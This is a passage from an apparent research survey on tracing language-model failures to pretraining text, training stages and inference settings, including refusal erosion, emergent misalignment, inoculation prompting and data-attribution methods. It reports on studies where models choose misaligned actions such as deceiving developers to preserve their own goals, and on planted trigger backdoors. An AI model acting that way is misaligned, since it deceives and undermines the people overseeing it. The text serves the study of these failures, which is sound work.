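The interaction between the text used at the end of pretraining and the preference training is 8.2 points. It also appears on a ratio scale, since preference training multiplies the failure rate by 4.1 in the web-text branch and by 3.0 in the safety-text branch.

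Replacing the web text with safety text would have prevented 16% of the failures, but someone who tested the checkpoints in order would miss this, because the web text looks slightly better than the safety text before preference training. Most of the failures appear during preference training, so the tester would blame that stage. Skipping it would indeed have prevented 75% of the failures.

The interaction varied little across three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. However, the seeds repeat the fine-tuning, preference training and evaluation but not the last stretch of pretraining, so the effect of the text is probably more uncertain than that figure suggests. Three runs are also too few to establish that the branches were equal beforehand. That matters less here because the safety-text branch started with slightly more failures and ended with fewer, so a better starting point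 can't explain its advantage.

The comparison also depends on what replaces the safety text. Lu and colleagues gave the same post-training to a model with no extra pretraining, and its refusal fell by 37.8 points. The model trained on safety text kept 13.8 more points than that one, and 5.6 of those came from training on extra text of any kind, even web pages.

It is unclear why the safety text helps. Copying refusal phrases is an unlikely explanation, because the discussions of norms contained more of them yet gave no consistent protection. The mathematical pages and the differently filtered web text did not help either. But the synthetic educational text, which was not about safety, gave partial protection, and its branch did not differ significantly from the safety-text branch after preference training. Lu and colleagues also checked whether preference training had changed the safety-text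 branch less, but the weights of the two main branches moved by almost exactly the same amount.

In a further experiment, two branches were trained on both the safety text and the filtered web text, in opposite orders. Refusal fell by an average of 20.9 points in the branch trained on the safety text last and by 35.9 points in the branch trained on it first. The documents were the same for both models, so a list of their training data would not distinguish them. One could attribute the effect of the order to the data or to the training procedure, depending on the convention.

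The effect also appears outside preference training. After supervised fine-tuning, Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach the two main branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both learned the task about equally well, reaching 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text branch and 6.1 points in the safety-text branch. With a different arithmetic task, the losses were 18.2 and 10.5 points.

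The experiment gave a similar result with Pythia-1B, a model from another family. Preference training lowered refusal by 25.3 points after web text and by 10.5 after safety text. This is weaker evidence, because the two Pythia branches already differed by almost 5 points before preference training.

The effect shrinks when the last text is a smaller share of all the training text. At the 49-billion-token checkpoint, 500 million tokens amount to about 1% of the earlier training, and the safety text preserved 9.1 points of refusal in this comparison. Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment from later checkpoints. After 504 billion tokens, when the same text was 0.1% of the earlier training, it preserved 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5 between seeds. After 4 trillion tokens, it preserved about half a point.

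They also kept the early checkpoint and shortened the text instead. Fifty million tokens, again 0.1%, still had a clear effect, and 5 million had almost none. Lu and colleagues conclude that the relative amount of text determines the size of the effect. The two results at 0.1% don't match well, though, so how long the model has already trained may matter too.

The safety-text branch's higher refusal rate also doesn't show that it was safer. It refused more harmless requests as well, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' outputs were. The interaction that Lu and colleagues measured affects refusal, and their tests of flattery and personality gave no consistent result.

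### Pretraining on text about AI

Tice and colleagues tested whether a model learns to misbehave from reading about AI systems that misbehave. They trained larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens in a midtraining phase. They changed the data throughout pretraining, but varied only the material about AI.

One model received the unfiltered text. Another received the text with most discussion of AI filtered out, along with stories about sinister non-human intelligences. A third received the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about misaligned AI, which made up about 1% of its training. The fourth received a similar quantity of documents about AI systems that behave well in difficult situations. All four then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization.

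Each test question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers to preserve the model's own goals. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. The last column shows the results with a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation, telling the model it is a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

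| Pretraining text | Before post-training | After, no system prompt | After, "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| filtered | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| with documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| with documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 13% | 9% |

The synthetic documents describe situations like those in these questions, which could exaggerate the result. But the documents about well-behaved AI also lowered the misalignment rate before post-training from 40% to 6% on other questions, for which Tice and colleagues generated no documents.

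The documents about misaligned AI had the strangest effect. Compared with the unfiltered text, they raised the misalignment rate by 6 points before post-training but lowered it by 8 points after post-training without a system prompt. Taken at face value, this is an interaction of −14 points. The documents about well-behaved AI lowered the rate by 36 points before post-training and 22 points after it.

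These differences suggest an interaction between pretraining data and post-training but don't measure it cleanly. Tice and colleagues used different question formats for the base and post-trained models. The base models' questions began by telling the model that it was an artificial intelligence, whereas the post-trained models were told this only if a system prompt said so. The change from one column to the next therefore reflects both post-training and a change at inference.

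Tice and colleagues also did only one training run per mixture, because of the cost, so their error bars show variation across eight ways of presenting the questions, not between runs. They cite *PolyPythias* as evidence that pretraining is stable, but its largest models have about one-seventeenth as many parameters as theirs. The 6-point difference could plausibly be noise, especially as it vanished on the other questions. The gap of 35% against 13% after post-training is more convincing because it is so much larger, and the format problem doesn't affect it because both models answered the same questions in the same format.

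When Tice and colleagues added documents about misaligned AI only during midtraining, using about a tenth as many, the rate after post-training was 45%, compared with 35% for unfiltered text. They suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. That would explain why adding the documents throughout pretraining had the opposite effect, but they did not test this explanation.

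The system prompts provide a better-controlled comparison between pretraining data and inference. On the questions without matching documents, adding "You are an AI assistant" raised the misalignment rate from 29.2% to 38.8% in the model trained on unfiltered text, but only from 24.6% to 25.7% in the filtered model. The interaction is 8.5 points. This fits the idea that the prompt makes a model act as it has learned to expect AI to act, although each pair of rates comes from only one pretraining run.

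Blame for the same result can fall on different stages, depending on the comparison. An operator who noticed the increase would reasonably blame the system prompt. A researcher who compared the two models under that prompt would attribute 13.1 points of misalignment to the discussion of AI in the pretraining text. Both would be right, and both effects would include the 8.5 points.

### Narrow fine-tuning and broad misalignment

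Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested whether emergent misalignment depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

Askin and colleagues ran their pretraining experiment with an artificial language and GPT-2-small, a very small model by current standards. Each task in the language has two valid answers, and they arbitrarily labeled one aligned and the other misaligned. They pretrained four models on data in which the misaligned answer made up 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% or 100% of the examples. They then trained each model to give the aligned answer on all tasks, fine-tuned it for eight steps on misaligned answers to one task in one domain,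 and measured how often the misaligned answer appeared elsewhere.

When the fine-tuning used an easy task, the pretraining mixture made little difference, and the misaligned answer appeared 15% to 18% of the time. With a hard task, the rate rose from about 7% to 15% as the pretraining data became more misaligned. It also rose from 20% to 37% of the rate on the task and domain used for fine-tuning, so stronger learning of the bad examples doesn't fully explain the increase.

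This suggests an interaction between pretraining and fine-tuning, but the rates don't subtract how often each model gave the misaligned answer before the narrow fine-tuning. If the model with more misaligned pretraining already gave it more often, part of the increase didn't come from the fine-tuning. With only four models, some of the increase could also be due to chance.

Askin and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for natural language. Tice and colleagues have some evidence from their larger models, but they made a different comparison. They tested whether pretraining on documents about well-behaved AI reduced emergent misalignment, and found that it did not.

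In another experiment, Askin and colleagues used Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters, to study distillation, in which a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to each next token. Normally the teacher also writes the text the student learns from, so data and training change together. To separate them, Askin and colleagues made one model misaligned by fine-tuning it on medical tutoring and another by fine-tuning it on summaries about sports. They then tested all four combinations, with either model as the teacher and either writing the responses.

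| Teacher's misaligned fine-tuning | Responses from the medical model | Responses from the sports model |
|---|---|---|
| medical tutoring | 52.8% | 51.7% |
| sports summaries | 12.8% | 16.4% |

The table gives the student's average misalignment rate on four kinds of question. Changing the teacher changes the rate by 40 or 35 points, depending on who wrote the responses, whereas changing who wrote the responses changes it by at most 4. The interaction is 4.7 points, small enough that it might disappear with a few repeated runs. If the responses count as data and the teacher's probabilities as part of the training objective, nearly all the difference is due to training.

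But both sets of responses came from misaligned models answering the same prompts. In a separate experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, Askin and colleagues kept the teachers and replaced prompts on everyday subjects with math problems. The student's average misalignment rate fell from 71.5% to 31.8%, even though there were about six times as many math examples. Data can therefore make a large difference in distillation, and it made little in the first experiment because the two datasets were so similar.

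### Prompts during training and prompts in use

A prompt is normally part of inference, but it can also be part of a training example. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) uses this to limit what a model learns from bad examples. The developer adds a system prompt such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to examples of insecure code, fine-tunes the model on them, and leaves the prompt out when people use the model. Because the prompt explains the bad behavior in the training examples, the model is less likely to generalize it to other situations.

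The resulting model rarely showed emergent misalignment with no system prompt, or with one that described it as helpful, honest and harmless. But it had still learned the behavior. The prompt "You are evil" brought it back easily, and "You write insecure code" did so to some degree. Even "You write secure code", which an operator might well add to make the model safer, had an effect.

These tests show that inference determines whether the behavior appears in a model trained this way. Measuring the interaction requires four rates, from models trained with and without the inoculation prompt, each tested with and without a prompt such as "You are evil". The interaction would be the difference between how much inoculation helps with that test prompt and how much it helps without it. Because operators use many different prompts, there is no reason to expect a single figure for the benefit of inoculation.

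If the model gives a misaligned answer only because an operator added "You write secure code", removing the insecure code from the fine-tuning data or changing the training prompt might also have prevented that answer.

According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), another 2025 paper on the method, by Wichers and colleagues, found that inoculation prompts tend to work better when they bring out more of the bad behavior before fine-tuning. In the 2026 paper's tests, the prompts often failed to bring out emergent misalignment before fine-tuning, possibly because the models had learned to refuse harmful requests. Together these findings suggest that earlier safety training could weaken inoculation, but establishing this would require inoculating otherwise identical models with and without the safety training.

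### From small models to large ones

Most of this evidence comes from models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, and some comes from much smaller ones. Nadkarni and colleagues ran similar experiments on models of two sizes, which gives some idea of how well such results hold across model sizes. They used keyword search to find the documents most relevant to questions the model had just learned to answer, replaced those documents, and retrained the model.

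| Test | Fall in accuracy, 1 billion parameters | Fall in accuracy, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 41.5 points | 30.0 points |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 18.5 points | 12.7 points |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 13.8 points | 38.0 points |

Accuracy fell in every case, but the larger model's accuracy fell less than the smaller model's on two tests and almost three times as much on the third. Differences in the stretch of training or the number of documents replaced may explain some of this.

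Interactions between stages can also grow with training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) examines chess-playing language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters. The more games a model had seen in pretraining, the faster it improved during reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A one-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern. These results concern ability rather than misbehavior, but they mean an interaction too small to notice after brief training might be substantial after longer training.

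The result of Lu and colleagues suggests the opposite, because their effect nearly disappeared after 4 trillion tokens. But they never used more than 500 million tokens of safety text. A developer's last phase can be far larger relative to the training before it. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, midtraining made up 9% of the base model's training. The one-billion-parameter results don't show whether safety text on that scale would protect a large model's refusals.

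A small factorial experiment can therefore show that an interaction is possible and give a reason to look for it in a larger model, but its percentages are not estimates for that model. Measuring the larger model's percentages directly would require retraining it several times, so developers have a strong incentive to use estimators that avoid retraining.

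## Estimating the effect of data and training stages without retraining

Data attribution methods estimate, without retraining, how a model would have behaved if certain examples had been absent from its training data. Most of them approximate how the model would change if an example counted very slightly less, which is easier, and then extrapolate to removing the example completely. The extrapolation can be very accurate for a few examples picked at random. It is much less reliable for large groups of similar examples, which are usually what people want to blame, and its standard form leaves out interactions between examples.

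### The influence function

Suppose each training example has a multiplier, which is 1 if the example counts normally and 0 if it is absent. Let f be a measured behavior of the finished model, such as its loss (the error that training tries to reduce) on one test question. The influence function is the slope of f with respect to an example's multiplier. Removing the example lowers its multiplier by 1, so the predicted change in f is the negative of the slope.

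When the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, the slope has an explicit formula. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, write the predicted effect of removing some examples as:

predicted effect = ∇f · H⁻¹ · g

- g is the sum of the removed examples' gradients. A gradient shows how an example's loss responds to each of the model's weights, and so how hard the example was pulling on them.
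- H, the Hessian, is the curvature of the total training loss. Multiplying by its inverse turns a pull into a distance. Where the curvature is steep, the weights move little when one pull disappears.
- ∇f shows how much the measured behavior changes when the weights move.

We can check the formula by hand on a model with one weight, which learns the average of its training values by minimizing half the squared error. If the values are 1, 3, 10 and 10, the trained weight is 6. Each value adds 1 to the curvature, so H is 4, and the gradient for a 10 is 6 − 10 = −4. The formula predicts that removing one of the 10s would lower the weight by 1, to 5. Retraining on 1, 3 and 10 gives 4.67. The formula gets the direction right but understates the change, because it uses the curvature of all four examples although only three remain.

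Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to modern machine learning in 2017. Two later methods are also standard points of comparison. Datamodels (2022) retrain a model on many subsets of the data, then fit an equation that predicts the outcome from which examples were included. TRAK (2023) avoids most of the retraining by using compressed gradients from a few trained models.

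The explicit formula doesn't hold for deep networks because their loss is not convex, so for years researchers relied on approximations. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the slope exactly by working backward through the training run. It starts with the sensitivity of f to the final weights. At each earlier step, it reloads the saved weights and the batch of examples, calculates how each example affected f through that step, and carries the sensitivity back one more step. An example's slope is the sum of its contributions over all the steps.

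The calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and it must be repeated for every test question. That might be acceptable for one serious transcript from a user. For a failure rate over thousands of questions, the only realistic choice is a less accurate method that needs less compute.

### Testing the estimates against retraining

The usual test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers remove a random part of the training data, retrain, and record the new model's output on a test question. They repeat this for many random subsets and calculate the rank correlation between the observed outputs and the method's predictions. A score of 1 means the method ranked the subsets in exactly the right order.

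With 1% of the data removed, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, achieves a rank correlation of 0.96 for a small image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on instructions. The best earlier methods reached about 0.25 on the image classifier and did no better than guessing on Gemma. Calculating shares of blame also requires the size of the change, which a rank correlation doesn't test. MAGIC predicts the size well, whereas two leading alternatives, TRAK and EK-FAC, were wrong by at least a factor of ten.

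*Bergson* (2026), which describes an open-source attribution library, reproduced part of this work. It fine-tuned GPT-2 with nearly the same settings, retrained it 400 times, and obtained scores comparable to the published ones for MAGIC and two other methods.

The accuracy falls as more of the data is removed, and the decline is visible by 20%. A slope describes f only near the point where it was measured, and removing a fifth of the data moves far from that point.

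Randomness in training complicates the comparison with older methods. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the random seed and ask how one particular model would have changed. Older methods predict the average over many seeds, and the variation around that average counts against them. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, work out how much this matters. Let λ be the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets, and let R be the number of retraining runs averaged for each subset. Then, for an ordinary correlation:

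observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

For the same type of image classifier, λ was typically 3.43. A method that predicted the average perfectly would therefore score only about 0.48 with one run per subset, and 0.77 with five. So part of the gap between 0.96 and 0.25 is probably due to the methods predicting different quantities. The problem is smaller in language tasks, where λ was 0.39 for GPT-2 and 0.19 for BERT, an older language model.

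Vary and colleagues show how to estimate and correct for the noise, which reproduces the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retraining runs. These tests are still small because they require retraining. Researchers mostly run them on language models they have fine-tuned, so the scores are weak evidence of how well anyone can trace a failure to pretraining text.

### Adding up the scores of a group

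A developer rarely suspects just one example. The standard way to estimate the effect of removing a group is to add its members' scores. This follows from the formula, in which g is a sum, but it works only if the examples don't interact.

In the one-weight model, the formula underestimates the effect of removing both 10s. It predicts that removing each one lowers the weight by 1, so removing both should lower it by 2, from 6 to 4. Retraining on the remaining examples, 1 and 3, gives a weight of 2, so the actual fall is 4. Adding exact scores for the single examples would also give too small a fall. Removing one 10 and retraining lowers the weight by 1.33, and twice that is only 2.67. Each score understates the importance of its 10 because the other 10 is still in the training data.

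Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, call this amplification and give an exact formula for linear regression. Let h be an example's leverage, a measure of how strongly it determines the model's prediction for itself. If the data contains c identical copies, then:

effect of removing all c copies = effect of removing one × c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

In the one-weight model, the leverage h is 1/4 and the number of copies c is 2, so removing both copies has three times the effect of removing one. With five copies and a leverage of 0.1, removing all five has nine times the effect of removing one. This ratio grows without limit as ch approaches 1, so a cluster of near-identical documents can have a very large effect even though each document seems harmless. The same problem arises when one copy of a false claim is in the pretraining text and another is in the fine-tuning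 examples.

Conversely, removing either of two examples may raise a prediction, but removing both may raise it less than removing only one. Hu and colleagues call this cancellation.

Because of both effects, the examples with the highest scores may not be the group whose removal would change the model most. Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen even in linear regression with an exact score for each example. Removing one example, recalculating the scores of the rest, and then choosing the next works better because the new scores account for the examples already removed. But it takes much more computation and only partly solves the problem.

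An earlier experiment seems to show the opposite. For each of five datasets, Koh and colleagues built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. They chose many of the groups to be as hard as possible for the scores to predict, such as by grouping examples with similar features. They then removed each group, retrained a simple classifier, and compared the result with the sum of the group's scores. The rank correlations between the two ranged from 0.89 to 0.99.

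The two findings are compatible because Koh and colleagues measured agreement over thousands of groups, while Hu and colleagues looked for the single most influential one. A method can fail badly on that one group without lowering the average much. Koh and colleagues, who used only convex models, also found large errors in the estimated size of the effects, mostly underestimates, and constructed cases in which the good correlation breaks down. Their results support using summed scores to decide which of two data sources to investigate first, but not to say that one source caused 60% of a failure.

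They found one exception. The sum did not reliably understate the change when removing a group lowered the loss on a test question. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, suggest a reason, pointing out that the additivity comes from stopping at the first-order approximation and is not a property of retraining. Their method adds a second-order term for each pair of examples, which is positive if the two push the model in similar directions.

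This term increases the estimated harm from removing a group of similar helpful examples and reduces the estimated benefit from removing a group of similar harmful ones. A developer who just adds up the scores of many near-identical harmful examples may therefore overestimate how much removing them would help. In tests on six combinations of dataset and model, estimates that included the extra term tracked the results of real retraining substantially better than the plain sum did.

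How much the interactions matter depends on the task. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) uses a task designed to have many interactions. Each question required three arithmetic steps, and the training data came in 24 groups that each taught one step. Groups that taught the same step could replace one another, but answering required all the steps. An additive datamodel fitted to 1,024 training runs on different subsets predicted results for unseen subsets with a normalized squared error of 0.67. A datamodel that allowed interactions reduced the error to 0.07.

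The gain was smaller when Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, on facts about sport and music. The additive version explained 58% of the variation between subsets and the interactive one 67%, which is still a real improvement given that nobody had designed the task to favor the interactive version.

Finding the responsible documents is also difficult in language models. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), both redundant documents and distractors, which resemble the relevant text without supporting the answer, make attribution less accurate. Scoring a document by its few most relevant tokens, instead of averaging over all of them, improved the results.

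### Data Shapley

Data Shapley, which Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou proposed in 2019, applies the Shapley value to training data, treating each example as a separate cause. Calculating the values exactly requires training a model on every possible subset of the data. Heidari and colleagues did this for eight groups of data, which took 256 training runs of a very simple model. Twenty-four groups would take almost 17 million runs, and real training sets contain millions of examples, so researchers estimate the values from a limited number of runs.

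In one test, Heidari and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model, to sort news stories by topic. They estimated Shapley values from 128 runs with five kinds of datamodel, and the typical relative error was between 33% and 37% for every kind. Allowing interactions made little difference here. That error is large for a number that people might use to pay data suppliers or apportion blame.

### What the scores hold fixed

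All these methods vary only the data. Ilyas and Engstrom write the model's output as a function of the examples' multipliers alone, and treat the architecture, optimizer, learning rate and the rest of the setup as parts of a fixed learning algorithm. A score for some fine-tuning examples therefore predicts the effect of removing them with everything else unchanged.

Developers who removed training data would often make other changes too, such as training for longer or replacing the missing material. With a filter like Olmo 3's, the problems used in later reinforcement learning would also change. A score calculated within one phase of training leaves out these changes.

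MAGIC also needs training to be "smooth", meaning that a small change in the data doesn't alter the slopes wildly. Many standard training setups aren't smooth. One workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the examples the model saw in those steps.

Holding the rest of the pipeline fixed also hides the interaction between stages. Of the 34 points that flawed data adds to the medicine assistant's failure rate, 30 also depend on the flawed scoring rule. A developer who applied even a perfect attribution method to that system alone would find the 34-point effect but could not tell how much of it depends on the scoring rule.

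The developer could use attribution to help measure this interaction by training one model with each scoring rule, estimating the effect of the same examples in both, and subtracting one estimate from the other. With a method like MAGIC, that would take two training runs instead of the four in a factorial experiment, plus the computation for the attribution. The result would contain the errors of both estimates, so it would be trustworthy only for a large interaction.

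### Scoring a whole stage of training

Zhang and colleagues extend the idea from examples to training stages, estimating how the final model would differ if the developer had skipped a stage's updates.

1. For each update in the stage, record how much it changed the weights and the optimizer's momentum, which carries part of earlier updates into later ones.
2. Carry that change forward through every later step of training. At each step, a matrix shows how a small difference beforehand becomes a difference afterwards, given the learning rate, the momentum and the curvature of the loss on that batch.
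3. At the end of training, multiply the resulting difference in the weights by the gradient of the measured behavior. This gives the estimated effect of one update.
4. Add the effects of all the updates in the stage.

The method improves on scores that consider only data because it also accounts for how the developer trained the model. When Zhang and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value partway through a run, the scores of later updates fell. Likewise, a block of bad examples would get a smaller score under a lower learning rate.

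#### Why the sum contains no interaction

Because the last step only adds, the estimated effect of skipping two stages together always equals the sum of the estimated effects of skipping each one. The estimated interaction is therefore zero for any model. Lu and colleagues measured an interaction of 8.2 points between the last pretraining text and preference training. A first-order score could not have detected this interaction, even with accurate estimates of each separate effect.

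The scores of separate stages can still include effects that the stages produce jointly, because each score estimates the effect of a change to the actual training run, in which all the other stages were present. Accurate scores for the medicine assistant's data and training would add up to 68 points, more than its whole failure rate. If the effects were smaller, the total would look plausible despite the same kind of overlap.

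#### Why early stages are the hardest to judge

Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how wrong an estimate can be:

error ≤ ½ · L · D² · exp(2ηΛ × steps remaining)

D is the total size of the changes the stage made, L depends mainly on how quickly the curvature and the measured behavior change, and η is the highest learning rate. Λ describes how unstable training is. The remaining steps run from the beginning of the stage to the end of training.

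The exponential term arises because a small difference in the weights changes the next gradient, and so the next update. If each step can enlarge the difference by a constant factor, the possible enlargement grows exponentially with the number of steps. When ηΛ is 0.001, the term is about 7 with 1,000 steps left and about 22,000 with 5,000 steps left. Pretraining has the weakest guarantee because it comes first, with the most steps left after it, and makes the largest changes.

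This is an upper limit, and the real errors may be far smaller. To measure them, Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers in three stages, skipped each stage in turn, and retrained the stages after it. The table gives the correlation between the estimated and the actual effects.

| Task | Model | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blond hair in photographs (CelebA) | ResNet-18 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
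| toxic comments (CivilComments) | Gemma 3 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| enlarged hearts in X-rays | DenseNet-121 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

The results for photographs fit the theory well and those for comments fit it roughly, but the X-ray results do not, because the last stage has the lowest correlation. The runs were short, with only 1,000 images per stage for the photographs and the X-rays, so errors had less time to grow than in a long pretraining run.

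Zhang and colleagues calculated each of these correlations across test examples, within a single stage. A high value means that the method can identify which photographs or comments the stage affected most, but not that it can compare stages. If every estimate for stage 1 were ten times too small, its correlation would not change, but stage 1 would look much less important than it was.

The three stages also differed only in their data. In the X-ray task, for example, the model learned from American, then Spanish, then Vietnamese images. None of these experiments compared pretraining with preference training or reinforcement learning, which is the comparison people usually mean when they blame a training stage for a language model's failure.

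#### Finding a stage to inspect

The method seems more useful for deciding which parts of training to investigate. In another experiment with the photographs, Zhang and colleagues divided one training run into ten blocks and scored how much each had taught the model about gender, which it was not supposed to use when judging hair color. Retraining confirmed that the scores had identified the right blocks. Skipping the two highest-scoring blocks reduced the average log-likelihood of the correct gender by 0.11, while skipping the lowest-scoring block increased it by 0.09.

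The method worked less well when the problem was spread out. Zhang and colleagues planted examples in an image dataset that taught the model to respond to a hidden trigger. The scores clearly identified the bad batches when the planted examples were concentrated in a few of them, but couldn't separate bad batches from good ones when every batch contained some.

Zhang and colleagues say it remains an open question whether the method can work for large models. The language models in their scaling tests had between 70 million and 410 million parameters, and fine-tuning adjusted fewer than 800,000 of them. In those tests, the estimates correlated well with the results of retraining, at 0.87 or above. But the method requires a record of gradients and optimizer states from the training run, and saving it made training the image models three to six times slower.

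#### No place for inference

The score also omits inference. It usually measures log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model gives to a correct answer, but a user sees only the text that the sampling rule produces from such probabilities.

A training stage's effect on the failure rate depends on how the model is run. Suppose a stage raises the probability of a wrong token from 10% to 20% at a temperature of 1, which adds 10 percentage points to the failure rate. At a temperature of 0.5, the wrong token's probability rises only from about 1% to 6%, so the stage adds about 5 points. If the operator always picks the most probable token, the stage adds none.

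### Tracing odd behavior to a fine-tuning dataset

A developer may not need a numerical score for every example. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) looks for patterns in the training data that could explain a strange behavior, then in some cases tests the explanation by retraining. "Chunky" refers to how developers assemble post-training data from separate datasets, each with its own purpose and accidental patterns.

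One study examined Tülu 3, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built from Meta's Llama 3.1 and released with its fine-tuning data. For each of about 940,000 training examples, a language model first listed ten features of the prompt and ten of the response. Given an odd answer, the study's tool identifies the feature that makes it odd, finds the 1,000 most similar response features in the data, and counts which prompt features most often accompany them.

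For instance, Tülu 3 sometimes writes computer code in reply to formally worded questions unrelated to programming. The tool traced this to prompts with elaborate vocabulary, which accompanied 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the fine-tuning data, 85% of them in one coding dataset.

Such a count is only a correlation and doesn't show what would happen without the dataset, so Murray and colleagues tested some explanations directly. Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part math problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that occurs in more than 100,000 training examples. When Murray and colleagues removed the phrase from the data and retrained the model, it never used the phrase. Its use of the phrase is fully attributable to those examples, although other stages could also have been necessary.

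In a more serious case, Tülu 3 learned to reject true claims phrased like the false ones it was trained to correct. It would deny, for example, that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The fine-tuning dataset coconot contains about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users, and about 250 training examples correct false claims about inventions, such as the one implied by asking when James Watt invented the airplane.

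Murray and colleagues trained models with different numbers of these examples. Using fewer of them reduced the false denials, and so did adding examples that accepted true claims. All the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. Because removing data and adding data both helped, whether the fault lay in what the dataset contained or in what it lacked depends on which repair one has in mind.

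Leaving out the coconot dataset as well lowered the general rate at which the model contradicted users. Murray and colleagues take this as a sign that the datasets interact. Their conclusion would have support if the invention examples had a different effect with coconot than without it, but the general rate would also fall if the datasets' effects simply added.

Murray and colleagues traced behaviors of the finished assistant to its supervised fine-tuning data, but their retrained models did not go through most of the later pipeline, including full reinforcement learning. Their comparison of Tülu 3's released checkpoints showed that later training strengthened some of the habits and weakened others. None of the habits they tracked disappeared, and they found no way to predict the changes. Retraining without a dataset can therefore show that the dataset caused a habit at the end of fine-tuning,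 but not how much of the final model's failure rate it accounts for.

Tülu 3 was also less likely to deny true claims about inventions when other exchanges came before the question, even if the assistant contradicted the user in those exchanges. The same training examples would therefore cause many more failures for people who open with such a question than for people who ask it later in a conversation.

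## Tests that change only the inference stage

Testing the inference stage doesn't require retraining the model. A tester can keep the weights fixed, change one thing about how the model runs, such as the prompt, temperature, numerical precision or available tools, and collect many outputs under each condition.

Changing only the inference stage gives cleaner causal evidence than any experiment on data or training. The weights are fixed, so there is no variation between training runs, and more outputs always make the estimate more precise. If the medicine assistant gives 400 answers at each of two temperatures and fails on 40% at one and 20% at the other, the 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 6 points. Collecting 1,600 answers at each temperature would halve that margin.

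But these tests can't explain why the weights respond as they do. In the eight-rate table, a system whose only other flaw is in the data and one whose only other flaw is in the training both fail 4% of the time at the low temperature and 6% at the high one. A developer who varied the temperature would correctly measure its effect in either system, but couldn't tell which flaw was present.

### Rounding and batch size

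A model can give different answers to the same prompt even when the temperature is set to zero. That setting should make the answer the same every time, because the model then always picks the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, gave four models the same problems with greedy decoding on 12 hardware set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes (the number of prompts processed together). They ran the test in three number formats: BF16 and FP16, which store each number in 16 bits, and FP32, which uses 32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

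| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 points | 5.7 points | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 points | 6.0 points | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 points | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 points | 1.3 points | 0 |

The first model's 9.2 points are about what one would expect if a coin toss decided each of the 30 problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1 point, because gains and losses on individual problems mostly canceled out. The length of its AIME answers had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens.

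The variation comes from rounding. A computer rounds the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the hardware and batch size affect the order of the additions. This usually makes no visible difference. But in one answer, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, and gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65% on another. Greedy decoding therefore chose "know" on the first and "have" on the second, and each answer continued from there. The two DeepSeek models write long chains of reasoning in which the two most likely next words are often nearly tied, so their answers have many chances to diverge.

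Batch size and precision interact here, because changing the hardware or batch size alters the answers in BF16 but hardly ever in FP32. Either a more precise format or a fixed set-up would therefore remove nearly all the variation. The standard deviations show that large batches make answers different, but not that they make them worse.

A developer who tries to reproduce a user's transcript may get a different answer without having changed anything. Commercial services process many users' requests together, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by the company Thinking Machines Lab that identifies the effect of this batching as a main reason such services give inconsistent answers. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Specially written software can prevent this by making the outputs identical down to the last bit, but deterministic methods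 are usually slower.

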